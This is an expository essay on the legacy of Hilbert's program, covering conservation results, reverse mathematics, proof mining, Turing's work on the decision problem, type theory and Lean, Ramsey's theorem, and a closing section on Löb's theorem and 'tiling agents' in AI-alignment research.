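His main example is WKL₀, a system Friedman had defined in the 1970s, which uses ordinary logic and deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Its most important axiom, weak König's lemma, states that every infinite tree that branches at most two ways at each point has an infinite path. At every fork along such a path, at least one side leads to infinitely many further points, so the path can always continue that way. But no finite check shows which side it is, and a computer can generate some trees in which every infinite path is uncomputable. So the axiom asserts that certain infinite objects exist even where nobody can calculate them, which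 is the sort of reasoning Hilbert wanted to justify.

Friedman proved that WKL₀ is conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ statements. These have the form "for every x there is a y such that A(x, y)", where a calculation can check A. An example is "for every number there is a larger prime". If WKL₀ proves such a statement, then so does PRA, and there is a primitive recursive rule for finding y from x. Friedman's argument was not finitary, but Wilfried Sieg later described a procedure that turns each WKL₀ proof of such a statement into a PRA proof, and PRA can prove that the procedure works.

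This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem. PRA cannot prove outright that WKL₀ is consistent, because it would then also prove its own consistency. It does prove that a contradiction in WKL₀ would lead to a contradiction in PRA. A finitist who trusts PRA can therefore trust WKL₀ not to prove anything false about finite calculations.

WKL₀ proves a surprising amount of mathematics, including that a continuous function on a closed, bounded rectangle has a maximum, that many differential equations have solutions near their starting point, and that every countable field has an algebraic closure. It is also strong enough for contour integration, a technique from complex analysis that number theorists use to study primes. So any Π⁰₂ theorem about numbers that they prove this way also has an elementary proof.

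Simpson estimated that WKL₀ and somewhat stronger systems that are also conservative over PRA cover "at least 85% of existing mathematics". He did not explain how he arrived at this number, so it is best read as an expert's impression. Some familiar theorems certainly cannot be reduced to PRA. One is the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which states that every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence. Adding it to a weak base system yields all the axioms of Peano arithmetic, which is stronger than PRA.

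The reduction can also make proofs much longer. Zach cites a result of Patrick Caldon and Aleksandar Ignjatović that a system with slightly more induction than PRA has super-exponentially shorter proofs of some theorems. WKL₀ includes that system's axioms, so a finitary proof may exist but be too long for anyone to write down. Simpson grants that the reduction does not make people more confident that infinitary proofs are formally correct. He thinks it matters because it shows that the finitary conclusions of those proofs are true of the real world.

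### Reverse mathematics

Finding out which theorems reduce to PRA requires knowing which axioms each theorem needs. This is the subject of reverse mathematics, which Friedman and Simpson developed. Mathematicians normally derive theorems from axioms. In reverse mathematics they also assume the theorem and try to derive the axiom from it, using only a weak base system. If they succeed, no proof of the theorem can avoid that axiom or something equivalent to it.

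Simpson's example is the theorem about differential equations. The textbook proof uses the Ascoli lemma, which needs a system stronger than WKL₀. Simpson tried to show that the theorem also needs this system by deriving the system's main axiom from it. He could derive the axiom from the Ascoli lemma but not from the theorem, which suggested that the theorem might have a proof from weaker axioms. He eventually found one in WKL₀, though it was much harder than the textbook proof. He then derived weak König's lemma from the theorem, which showed that the theorem needs the full strength of WKL₀.

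Many theorems are equivalent to the main axiom of one of a few systems. In *Computational reverse mathematics*, Eastaugh (2018) describes the main philosophical use of these equivalences as finding the limits of different foundations. A finitist, for instance, can now see which theorems they would have to give up.

Feferman did similar work from stronger assumptions. He showed that much, and perhaps all, of the mathematics that scientists use can be carried out in a system that reduces to Peano arithmetic. Friedman has conjectured that every theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics* whose statement involves only finite objects has a proof in a very weak system, which PRA can prove consistent. Gödel's theorems rule out a general guarantee, but if Friedman is right, they rarely affect the theorems about finite objects that leading mathematicians publish.

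### Proof mining

A method that removes infinite objects from a proof can show that the proof is safe, and it can also reveal information that the proof's author had not noticed. In the 1950s Kreisel suggested that logicians use such methods for this second purpose. One of his examples was J. E. Littlewood's 1914 proof that a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is sometimes too low, although it had been too high for every x that anyone had checked. The proof did not show how far one would have to look to find such an x, because Littlewood argued separately for the case in which the unproved Riemann hypothesis is true and the case in which it is false. In 1952 Kreisel outlined how to extract a bound from the proof.

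In the 1990s, Ulrich Kohlenbach turned this idea into a systematic method, now called proof mining. *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024) notes that proof mining usually builds on other kinds of consistency proof than Gentzen's, such as one Gödel published in 1958.

A sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that never goes up must converge, but the usual proof gives no bound on how long this takes. In 1949 Ernst Specker constructed computable sequences of this kind for which no computable bound exists. Proof mining addresses a slightly weaker question: how far does one have to go to find a long stretch on which the sequence hardly moves?

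Suppose we want a stretch from place n to place 2n along which the sequence falls by at most 1/10. Some n no larger than 512 will work. Consider the ten stretches from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, and so on up to 512 to 1024. If the sequence fell by more than 1/10 on each, it would fall by more than 1 in total, which is impossible. The bound of 512 is the same for every such sequence.

Anyone can find the bound in this case by hand. In 2009 Kohlenbach and Laurențiu Leuștean extracted a bound of the same kind from Garrett Birkhoff's 1939 proof that certain long-run averages converge, where the bound is much harder to see.

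### Fragments that a machine can decide

In 1936, Church and Turing proved that no mechanical method can decide every statement of first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some". People working on decision methods had already solved important special cases.

Paul Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel solved one in 1928. It covers statements that begin with some number of "there is" phrases followed by some number of "for every" phrases, and that contain no function symbols. Russell's paradox has this form:

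- There is an x such that, for every y, y is a member of x if and only if y is not a member of y.

If a statement like this were true in some world, it would stay true after removing everything except the object that "there is" refers to, because a claim about everything still holds when there are fewer things. So it is enough to check worlds with one object. There, the statement becomes "x is a member of x if and only if x is not a member of x", which is false, so the statement is false in every world. With five "there is" phrases, one would check worlds with up to five objects. The method fails if "for every" comes first, as in "for every number there is a larger one", because such a statement may be true only in infinite worlds.

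Mojżesz Presburger's method for deciding whether statements in his arithmetic of addition are true removes the phrases "there is" and "for every" one at a time until only plain arithmetic remains. For example, it replaces "there is an x between y and z" with "y + 1 is less than z", which does not mention x.

Automated solvers such as Microsoft's Z3 use descendants of both methods to check software. For example, if a program has a counter i that is at least 0 and less than n, and it sets j to i + 1, a solver can confirm that j never exceeds n by showing that no whole numbers meet these conditions and also make j greater than n. Ivy, a tool for checking how networked computers coordinate, limits its queries to the Bernays–Schönfinkel class so that the solver can always reach an answer.

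These methods can be slow. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any decision method for Presburger's theory takes at least doubly exponential time on some statements. Solvers are still practical because most questions programmers ask are much easier than the worst case.

### Frege's theorem

Logicism also left a precise partial result. Frege had used Basic Law V, the axiom behind Russell's paradox, to prove a principle about numbers, and after that he hardly needed it. Philosophers now call it Hume's principle:

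- The number of Fs is the same as the number of Gs if and only if the Fs and the Gs pair off one to one.

A waiter who sees exactly one knife beside every plate knows that there are as many knives as plates, without counting either.

Frege's theorem is that the usual axioms of arithmetic follow from Hume's principle in second-order logic, which can talk about all properties as well as all objects. The derivation starts from three definitions:

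1. Zero is the number of things that are not identical to themselves.
2. A number n comes directly after m if there is a concept with n things under it, and leaving out one of them leaves m.
3. A natural number is anything that has every property that zero has and that always passes from a number to the next one.

Mathematical induction follows directly from the third definition. Frege counts the numbers themselves to show that they never run out, and his argument also works with Hume's principle in place of Basic Law V.

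Another relative consistency proof shows that Hume's principle, unlike Basic Law V, does not lead to a contradiction, at least if the ordinary theory of whole numbers and sets of them is consistent. The proof takes the whole numbers to be the only objects. It interprets "the number of Fs" as n + 1 if there are n Fs, and as 0 if there are infinitely many. Two concepts then get the same number exactly when the things under them pair off, as the principle requires.

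Charles Parsons noticed in 1965 that arithmetic follows from Hume's principle, and Crispin Wright worked out the derivation in 1983, some eighty years after Russell's letter. Wright and Bob Hale used this result to revive logicism. They argue that Hume's principle explains what "number" means, so anyone who understands the word can know arithmetic without relying on intuition.

The main objection to treating Hume's principle as a definition is that it implies there are infinitely many objects. Critics had refused to accept Russell and Whitehead's axiom of infinity as logic for much the same reason. Basic Law V has the same form as Hume's principle and once seemed just as harmless, so a defender has to explain why Hume's principle is a good definition and Basic Law V is not. Without such an explanation, Frege's theorem reduces arithmetic to logic and one further principle. That is a much smaller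 base than most people would have expected, but Frege had promised to reduce arithmetic to logic alone.

### Success or a change of goal

Simpson thinks Hilbert partly succeeded. He calls the results about WKL₀ "a remarkable vindication of Hilbert" and says that Gödel ruled out only a complete success. He writes that Gentzen's ordinals have "great scientific value" but are "not contributions to Hilbert's Program", because they are not finitary. By this test, a result can count without covering all of mathematics, but it must meet Hilbert's standard for the part it covers.

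Zach, more generously, thinks Hilbert's basic aim was always to study mathematical reasoning by mathematical means, and that consistency was just the question that interested him most. Hilbert's school had used broader methods than it officially allowed. On this reading, Gentzen continued the program, and ideas close to Hilbert's have been "hugely successful". This may be fair to Hilbert historically, but it describes the aim so broadly that almost any theorem about proofs would count towards it.

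The argument that the goal changed is that Hilbert wanted to answer people who doubted infinitary mathematics once and for all, but Simpson's estimate leaves out the more abstract parts of set theory, which Hilbert particularly wanted to defend. Proof mining is even further from the original goal, because someone who extracts a bound from a proof usually assumes the theorem is true and wants to know how large the numbers are.

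## Results the programs did not aim at

Work by Hilbert's school led to an explanation of what a computer program is, and Russell's invention of types led to software that checks proofs, though neither result was intended. Their work also led to a branch of combinatorics, which began as a lemma in a paper about logic.

### The decision problem

In a 1928 textbook, Hilbert and Ackermann posed the decision problem (in German, the *Entscheidungsproblem*), which was to find a procedure that determines, in finitely many steps, whether a given formula of first-order logic is valid, meaning true whatever its symbols stand for. Gödel soon proved that the valid formulas are exactly those that can be proved with the standard rules of logic, so the procedure would also determine whether a statement follows from a given list of axioms.

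The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* gives two reasons why the problem mattered so much. A mathematician who fails to find a proof does not know whether to keep looking, and a method for deciding whether a statement is provable would settle that. In 1921 Heinrich Behmann, a logician in Hilbert's circle, called such a method a "philosophers' stone" and imagined leaving theorem proving to "mathematical laborers". The method would also have answered Hilbert's question about consistency, since one could apply it to a statement and its negation to see whether both were provable.

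Other mathematicians hoped there was no such method. G. H. Hardy said in 1928 that if there were one, "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". Von Neumann suspected that the problem had no solution, but admitted he had no idea how to prove it.

A proof that no mechanical method exists has to start by defining "mechanical", because it must cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. A positive answer would not have required a definition, because everyone could have seen that following the proposed method took no insight.

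Alan Turing, a young mathematician at Cambridge, took up the problem in 1935, after Max Newman had lectured on it there. He began with a person doing a calculation. A Turing machine, as Paulson (2022) puts it in *On Turing machines*, is a model of "a man writing on paper at a desk". Turing made several observations about this person:

- They write symbols in squares, as in a child's arithmetic book. A long tape of squares would do as well as a page.
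- They use only finitely many different symbols. With infinitely many, some would look too similar to tell apart.
- They can take in only a few squares at a glance, and have to move along to see more.
- Only finitely many states of mind make a difference to the calculation.
- Their next step depends only on their state of mind and the symbols in front of them.

A finite table can therefore describe the whole calculation by listing, for each state and symbol, what to write, which way to move, and which state comes next. A machine that adds 1 to a binary number needs only one working state. It starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank square, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the 0 before them to 1, leaving 1100 (twelve).

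Nobody can strictly prove that Turing's machines can do everything a person can do by following rules, because the everyday idea of following rules has no exact definition, but there is good evidence that they can. Church had already proposed to define mechanical procedure through his lambda calculus, a notation for functions, and Gödel had defined a class of "recursive" functions. Andrew Appel, introducing an edition of Turing's Princeton thesis, notes that logicians proved these two definitions and Turing's equivalent. Turing's definition also gave a reason to believe that nothing was missing, since it started from what a person can do.

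A machine's table is a finite string of symbols, so it can be written on a tape. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine, followed by some input, and does what that machine would do with the input. The universal machine's table is long, and Chaitin remarks that it naturally had bugs, because Turing had no computer to test it on.

Turing then asked what no machine can do. The standard version of his argument concerns whether a program eventually halts or runs forever. Knowing this would help someone decide whether to keep waiting for a program to finish.

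1. Suppose a program H could determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input.
2. Use H to write a program D. Given the text of a program p, D asks H whether p stops when its input is its own text. If H answers yes, D runs forever. If H answers no, D stops.
3. Give D its own text. If D stops, then H answered no, so H was wrong. If D runs forever, then H answered yes, so H was wrong again.
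4. So no such H exists.

D is built much like Russell's class of all classes that are not members of themselves, but here the contradiction refutes only the supposition in step 1. (In Turing's 1936 paper the question was whether a machine keeps printing digits forever, and later authors recast it in terms of halting.)

Turing showed how to write, for any machine, a formula that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a certain symbol. Since no machine can determine in general whether another machine will ever print that symbol, no machine can determine in general whether a formula is provable. Church had reached the same conclusion slightly earlier.

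Chaitin derives another proof of incompleteness from the impossibility of the program H. Suppose a formal system proved only truths and could settle whether any given program stops. Then a machine could search through the system's proofs until it found the answer, and that machine would be H. So every formal system that proves only truths leaves some of these questions open. This proof covers all formal systems at once because Turing had made precise what it means for a machine to check a proof.

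Gödel's 1931 theorem already implied that the decision problem is unsolvable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody pointed this out until the logician Martin Davis did in 1965.

### From Russell's types to Lean

Around 1940 Newman wrote to Turing that he could hardly see what the formal apparatus of logic was about, if not "finding proofs which can be checked on a machine". The main proof-checking software today descends from Russell's theory of types.

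In 1932 Church published a foundation for logic based on functions instead of classes, and in 1935 his students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser proved it inconsistent. Church kept the part that dealt only with functions, the lambda calculus, and in 1940 he combined it with types. His system has a type of individuals and a type of truth values, and for any types A and B it has a type of functions from A to B. A property of individuals is a function that takes an individual and returns "true" or "false". No function can take itself as input, because a function from A to B would also have to be of type A.

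In 1967 the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn started Automath, a language for writing mathematics that a computer could check. By 1977 his student L. S. van Benthem Jutting had translated all of Edmund Landau's textbook *Foundations of Analysis* into it. The book builds the real and complex numbers from the axioms of arithmetic.

In the 1970s Robin Milner was building LCF, a system for proving facts about computer programs. A program that searches for proofs is large and complicated, and probably contains mistakes, so he wrote LCF in a new programming language, ML, that had a type called "theorem". Only a few short functions, one for each rule of inference, could produce an object of that type. The rest of the program could search for proofs in any way. A mistake there might stop it from finding a proof but could not make it accept an invalid one, so users had to trust only the short functions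 and the language.

The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf came to types from Brouwer's side of the dispute with Hilbert. Brouwer held that a proof is a construction. To prove that a number with some property exists, one must give a way of finding it, and to prove "A or B", one must be able to tell which holds. Martin-Löf turned this into a formal system by treating every statement as a type whose members are its proofs. A proof of "if A then B" is then a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "for every number there is a larger prime" is a function that takes a number n and returns a prime, together with proofs that it is prime and larger than n. Checking a proof means checking that an object has the right type, which compilers do routinely.

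Martin-Löf's first version of type theory, from 1971, had a type of all types, which was a member of itself. Jean-Yves Girard showed that it was inconsistent, using an argument related to the old paradoxes about sets. Martin-Löf replaced this type with an infinite series of types, each belonging to the next. Seventy years after Russell's letter, the solution was again to sort things into levels.

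Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, combines these ideas. Its statements are types, its types come in an endless series of levels, and a small kernel checks every proof, however someone found it. This is a complete Lean proof:

`theorem two_plus_one : 2 + 1 = 3 := rfl`

The statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. `rfl` is a ready-made proof that anything equals itself. Lean accepts it here because both sides work out to the same number. If the statement were 2 + 1 = 4, Lean would report that the proof has the wrong type. It would give the same kind of error for "S is a member of S", where S is a set of numbers, because S is not a number.

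Most people who write mathematics in Lean do not share Brouwer's views. They freely assume that every statement is either true or false, which follows in Lean from an extra axiom. They use his idea of proof because it suits a computer.

### A machine-checked refutation

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, recalls in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that mathematicians had no good way to formalize a proof in 2000. In 2022 he still thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of one of his papers and verifying the result. Since then, AI systems have begun to find proofs as well. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 372 open problems, and several of the most important came with proofs in Lean. According to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), these include the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain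 problems, and a faster method for multiplying matrices.

Later that month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of rules about on-off switches. Each rule gives a position for each of three switches, and it is satisfied if at least one of them is in that position. The question, which belongs to the logic of "and", "or" and "not", is whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting will always answer it, but n switches have 2ⁿ settings, and with a few hundred switches that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

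Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that for some fixed c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps on its hardest inputs. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 raised to a constant times n × log log n / √(log n), apart from minor factors. As n grows, the fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed c.

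The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what the announcement claims. If the definition of "running time" had accidentally left out some of the steps, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of an uninteresting theorem. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the Lean statement and found that it expresses the intended result. He also calculated that the version of the algorithm that reaches the best bound tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the result has no direct practical use.

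People may be unable to follow a proof that a machine accepts. OpenAI asked the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand its proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to Xu Yue (2026) in *China Science Daily*, Impagliazzo said the first version they received was completely unreadable, and the team prepared a clearer one before publication. They also planned a working group to write a proof that people can read in full. Within days other researchers had posted simpler proofs, and Fortnow recommends starting with one by Ryan O'Donnell.

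Lean's proofs can be checked mechanically, as Hilbert wanted, but they have not helped produce the consistency proof he sought. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's system is consistent if ordinary set theory remains consistent when axioms about some extremely large infinite sets are added. People who trust Lean therefore rely on assumptions that Hilbert wanted to justify.

### Six people at a party

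Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who died in 1930 at 26, worked on a special case of the decision problem. He considered formulas whose only quantifiers are a series of "for every" phrases at the start. He called them interesting because they represent "general laws". He also wanted to know how many objects a world can contain if such a law holds in it.

Suppose that the objects are people at a party, that any two of them either know each other or are strangers, and that this law holds:

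- Among any three people, some two know each other and some two are strangers.

The law can hold at a party of five. If they sit in a circle and each knows only the two people next to them, any three of them include a pair who know each other and a pair who don't.

The law can't hold at a party of six. Ann, one of the six, either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose she knows Bob, Carol and Dan. If any two of them know each other, those two and Ann all know each other. If no two of them do, Bob, Carol and Dan are all strangers to each other. Either way the law fails. If Ann is a stranger to three people instead, the same argument works with "knows" and "is a stranger to" exchanged.

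Ramsey proved that, for any group size, every large enough party contains a group of that size in which either everyone knows everyone else or nobody knows anybody else. Guaranteeing a group of four, for example, requires eighteen guests.

This makes it easy to decide whether a law about any three people can hold at arbitrarily large parties. If such a law holds at a party, it also holds within any group of the guests. So if it can hold at arbitrarily large parties, it holds within a group where everyone knows everyone or one where nobody knows anybody. In a group like that, any three people look the same as any other three, so the law holds in such groups of every size. We therefore only need to check those two kinds of party. The law above fails at both, so it cannot hold at parties above a certain size. With several relations, or relations that need not be mutual, there are more kinds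 of party to check, but still only finitely many.

Ramsey didn't need his theorem to decide whether a law of this form can be true in some world, because checking worlds with one object is enough, as in the Bernays–Schönfinkel method. The general problem he hoped to help solve turned out to be unsolvable. Yet the theorem, which he had proved as a lemma, became the starting point of Ramsey theory, which studies how large a structure has to be before some kind of order is unavoidable. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington brought it back to logic by proving that Peano arithmetic cannot prove a slightly stronger version. The stronger version is a true statement about finite collections, and unlike Gödel's sentence, it was not built to be unprovable.

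### Whether Hilbert's failure gave us the computer

A popular story traces the modern computer to Hilbert's program. In it, Hilbert asked a question about the foundations of mathematics, Turing invented a machine to answer it, and engineers built the machine. Chaitin tells a version that he admits is exaggerated. James Case, reviewing books by Chaitin and Martin Davis in *The Roots of Computer Science in Symbolic Logic* (SIAM News), observes that Davis spends an entire book on more or less the same claim.

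Davis came to this view gradually. In his preface to Sommaruga and Strahm's *Turing's Revolution* (2015), he recalls learning to program a computer called ORDVAC in 1951, soon after teaching a course on Turing machines. He saw that programming ORDVAC was the same craft as designing Turing machines. By the 1980s he was arguing that Turing's universal machine had supplied the model for the all-purpose computer that stores its own program. The philosopher Jack Copeland agrees. In HuffPost's *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* (2013), he grants that von Neumann wrote the first paper on how to build such a computer electronically but credits the "fundamental conception" to Turing.

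John von Neumann's "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC" (1945) guided the first wave of modern computers around the world. Haigh (2014), in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer*, argues that the report would have been the same if Turing had never written his 1936 paper, except perhaps for a circuit notation that von Neumann borrowed from two authors who had cited Turing. Unlike Turing's machine, the EDVAC had numbered memory locations and instructions that combined an operation with an address. A century earlier, Charles Babbage had thought of a single machine that does different jobs when given different instructions, and by 1945 several groups had built such machines without Turing's help. Konrad Zuse's was running in Berlin in 1941. J. Presper Eckert, the chief engineer of the ENIAC, did not know of Turing's work when he was planning in January 1944 to keep programs and data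 in the same memory.

Haigh also points out that the success of computer projects in the late 1940s depended mostly on whether their builders could get large, fast memories to work. Eckert proposed storing bits as pulses of sound circulating in tubes of mercury, and Freddie Williams in Manchester stored them on the screen of a cathode ray tube. Mathematical logic doesn't help with building either kind of memory. Turing designed a computer after reading the "First Draft" but left before serious construction began, so Chaitin is wrong to say that he built the first computers in England.

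Von Neumann knew Turing's paper. In lectures from 1945, he explained the universal machine clearly and called it "simple and neat". But he added that the comparison with a real computer fails because nobody can wait forever for an answer, and he did not use the idea in any of his detailed designs from those years. The historian Edgar Daylight objects that a yes-or-no answer about Turing's influence is too simple, since people do not write down everything they know. He is right that archives are incomplete, but their gaps are not evidence that the influence was large.

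Some of the disagreement comes from treating the EDVAC design, the universal Turing machine and the stored-program computer as a single concept, a common mistake according to *Less is more in the Fifties* (2017). Haigh accepts that Turing's paper became one of the most important foundations of computer science as an academic subject. It did so in the 1950s, when people who already had computers wanted a theory of them. The evidence supports Haigh's account of the machine and Davis's account of the theory.

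Crediting the computer to the failure of Hilbert's program is also misleading. Hilbert and Ackermann posed the decision problem before Gödel proved his incompleteness theorems. If someone had found the decision method they hoped for, mathematicians would have wanted to run a long, tedious procedure on every open problem, which would have been a very good reason to build a computer.

### Whether the results would have come anyway

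A program can lead to a later result by raising the question that the result answers, by failing and so forcing people to try something new, or by leaving tools that others use for their own purposes. In each case, the result might have arrived without the program.

Alonzo Church, Turing and Emil Post reached equivalent definitions of mechanical procedure at nearly the same time, so the definition did not depend on any one of them. Post, in New York, independently published a definition in 1936 that was almost identical to Turing's, in which a worker moves along a row of boxes and marks or erases them by following fixed instructions. Davis and Wilfried Sieg argue in *Turing's Revolution* that the two definitions were so similar because both men started from the same idea of a single step in handling strings of symbols.

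Church and Turing were answering a question from Hilbert and Ackermann, and Post had begun around 1920 by looking for a decision method for *Principia Mathematica*. Their agreement on the definition is therefore good evidence that the question led to the answer, but weak evidence that anyone would have asked it without the foundational programs. Someone probably would have, once programmers had programs that failed to stop. The argument about D takes only a few lines and adapts a method that Georg Cantor published in 1891. Without the foundational programs, the theory might have arrived ten or twenty years later than it did, though this is a guess.

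Post's case also bears on whether failure was the cause. By about 1921, ten years before Gödel's paper, he had come to believe that the decision problem was unsolvable. Kleene judged that Turing, too, "had his own train of thought, quite unalloyed by any input from Gödel". People had a reason to define "mechanical" once they suspected that the problem was unsolvable, and several of them suspected this without Gödel's help.

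Russell introduced types because Frege's system was contradictory, and Martin-Löf added levels to his own type theory because its first version was contradictory too. But the people who turned types into software were mostly solving other problems. Milner wanted to verify programs, and John McCarthy used Church's notation for functions in his programming language LISP, published in 1960. McCarthy's borrowing from Church is documented. Chaitin notes that Gödel's 1931 paper also looks a lot like LISP to a modern reader, but that is only a resemblance people noticed afterwards.

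Proof checkers could have existed without types. Andrzej Trybulec started the Mizar project in Poland in 1973, and its checker, which people still use, is based on set theory. It is much harder to imagine a proof checker without formal systems, a tool that came from the foundational programs of Frege, Russell and Hilbert and that nobody has replaced.

Ramsey's theorem has the clearest test, because someone rediscovered it. In the early 1930s Esther Klein, a student in Budapest, asked her friends whether any large enough set of points in the plane, with no three in a line, must contain the corners of a convex polygon with a given number of sides. George Szekeres proved Ramsey's theorem while working on her problem, without knowing that Ramsey already had. He and Paul Erdős published the work in 1935, five years after Ramsey's paper.

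## Self-reference: when an agent must trust its own proofs

Trust in successor agents is the closest to Hilbert's program among the four topics that Soares and Fallenstein chose. Hilbert wanted a proof that mathematical reasoning never leads to a contradiction, and an AI system that designs its own replacement would similarly need a proof that the replacement's reasoning never leads to a harmful action. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to both proofs, though agent foundations researchers later found a use for it.

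### Löb's theorem

People who trust a formal system believe that whatever it proves is true. In 1955 Martin Löb showed how little of this belief the system itself can prove. Write □P for "the system proves P", expressed in Gödel's coding. Löb's theorem is:

- If a sufficiently strong system proves "if □P, then P", it already proves P.

The proof uses three facts about such systems:

- **(a)** If the system proves P, it also proves □P, because it can check the proof.
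- **(b)** The system proves that if □(if A, then B) and □A, then □B.
- **(c)** The system proves that if □A, then □□A. This is fact (a), proved inside the system.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the system proves "if □P, then P".
2. Gödel's method gives a sentence L that the system proves equivalent to "if □L, then P".
3. The system can now reason: suppose □L. By the equivalence, □(if □L, then P). By (c), □□L. By (b), □P.
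4. With step 1, P follows. So the system has proved "if □L, then P".
5. That is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L.
6. By (a), it proves □L. With step 4, it proves P.

If P is "0 = 1", then "if □P, then P" means that the system is consistent, so Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Löb's theorem also applies when P is a conjecture that the system can neither prove nor disprove. In that case, the system cannot prove that if P has a proof, then P is true.

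### Why a cautious agent rejects its own copy

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to AI in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents". An agent might be built to take an action only if a formal system T proves that the action is safe. This agent could have the option of building a successor that is faster and knows more, but follows the same rule with the same T.

1. The agent has to prove that building the successor is safe, which means that whatever the successor does will be safe.
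2. It cannot check a smarter successor's actions one at a time in advance.
3. It does know the successor's rule: if the successor takes action b, then T proves that b is safe.
4. To conclude that b really is safe, it needs T to prove "if □(b is safe), then b is safe" for every possible b.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. If T proved it for every b, then T would also prove that every catastrophic action is safe.

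So the agent refuses to build the successor, even if the successor is an exact copy. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also arises if the agent leaves itself running overnight, since it cannot foresee what tomorrow's version will do either.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains the name "tiling". A property tiles if an agent that has it would not want to change it, so the property repeats over time as a tile pattern repeats across a floor. Step 2 is what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle: a theorem about trust should not assume that an agent can predict what its successor will do.

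The obstacle is a limit result that rules out one simple design, in which an agent acts only on proof and passes on the same proof system to its successors. It is unclear whether anyone building AI would run into it. In the online discussion *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, one defender of the work granted that its value for building safe AI was "neither obvious nor certain", and that people able to build AI might solve the problem as a side effect of something else. But the defender argued that stating the problem this precisely lets people test their ideas by checking whether a proof goes through.

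### Ways around the obstacle

One way is to let each agent use a slightly stronger system than its successor. Suppose T₀ is Peano arithmetic, and T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every sentence P. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, because T₅ proves that T₄'s theorems are true. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, since no system proves its own soundness. But the sixth agent in the line uses T₀ and cannot approve a successor that also uses T₀. Starting higher up allows more generations, but each agent still trusts fewer proofs than the one before, even though the goal is to build smarter successors.

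Herreshoff found an infinite descending chain of theories, but it has a different flaw, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it presses the button unless it can prove that the button will be pressed later. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or put it off, and will put it off only with a proof that the button gets pressed after that. If the agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed, and puts it off. Every later version does the same, so the button never gets pressed. This is another limit result, and it counts in favor of the limit Löb's theorem places on self-trust, because an agent with unlimited trust in its successors can derive a false conclusion.

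Fallenstein proposed a compromise called parametric polymorphism, in which every generation uses the same system. In a simplified version, T has an extra symbol κ (kappa) for some unspecified whole number, and this axiom:

- If T proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than 0, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

Each agent acts only if T proves that nothing will go wrong for κ generations, counting its own. Suppose its successor follows this rule. If κ is greater than 0, the axiom implies that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 generations starting with the successor. The agent checks its own generation directly, which makes κ in total. If κ is 0, there is nothing to check. So the agent can approve the successor, and the successor can approve the next agent in the same way.

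The human designers can take κ to be a million, or any other number, and read the proof as a guarantee for that many generations. As *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* puts it, an agent of this kind never "discovers" anything about κ, so the chain does not weaken as the T₅ chain does. But the agent cannot prove even that κ is greater than 0, because it could then apply the axiom to "0 = 1" and prove T's own consistency. The method also does not guarantee that an agent will eventually reach a goal, because nobody can say in advance how many generations that takes. Both this method and the T₅ chain are partly useful.

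A more recent post, *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), uses a toy example in which a program answers two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts another program as its successor. The designers want every program in every chain of successors to take the chocolate. If the program accepts only successors that T proves will keep this up, it rejects its own copy, for the reason above. The post changes the definition of a good program:

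- A program is good if it takes the chocolate and T proves that each successor it accepts is good.

The program now accepts a successor only if T proves that the successor is good by this definition. The program itself is good, because it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves good. T can prove this, so the program accepts its own copy.

The argument doesn't establish that T's proofs are true, so anyone who concludes that the whole chain will take the chocolate must assume this separately. The post notes that someone had suggested the trick 13 years earlier, and describes it as brittle. For instance, the program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a safety proof exists instead of the safety proof itself, though a person would probably regard the two as equally safe.

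### Reflection in a working proof checker

Most of this work has not been implemented in software. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements part of it in HOL4, a proof checker based on Church's type theory. The implementation lets HOL4 infer φ from "φ is provable in HOL", which is the step an agent needs to trust another agent's proofs.

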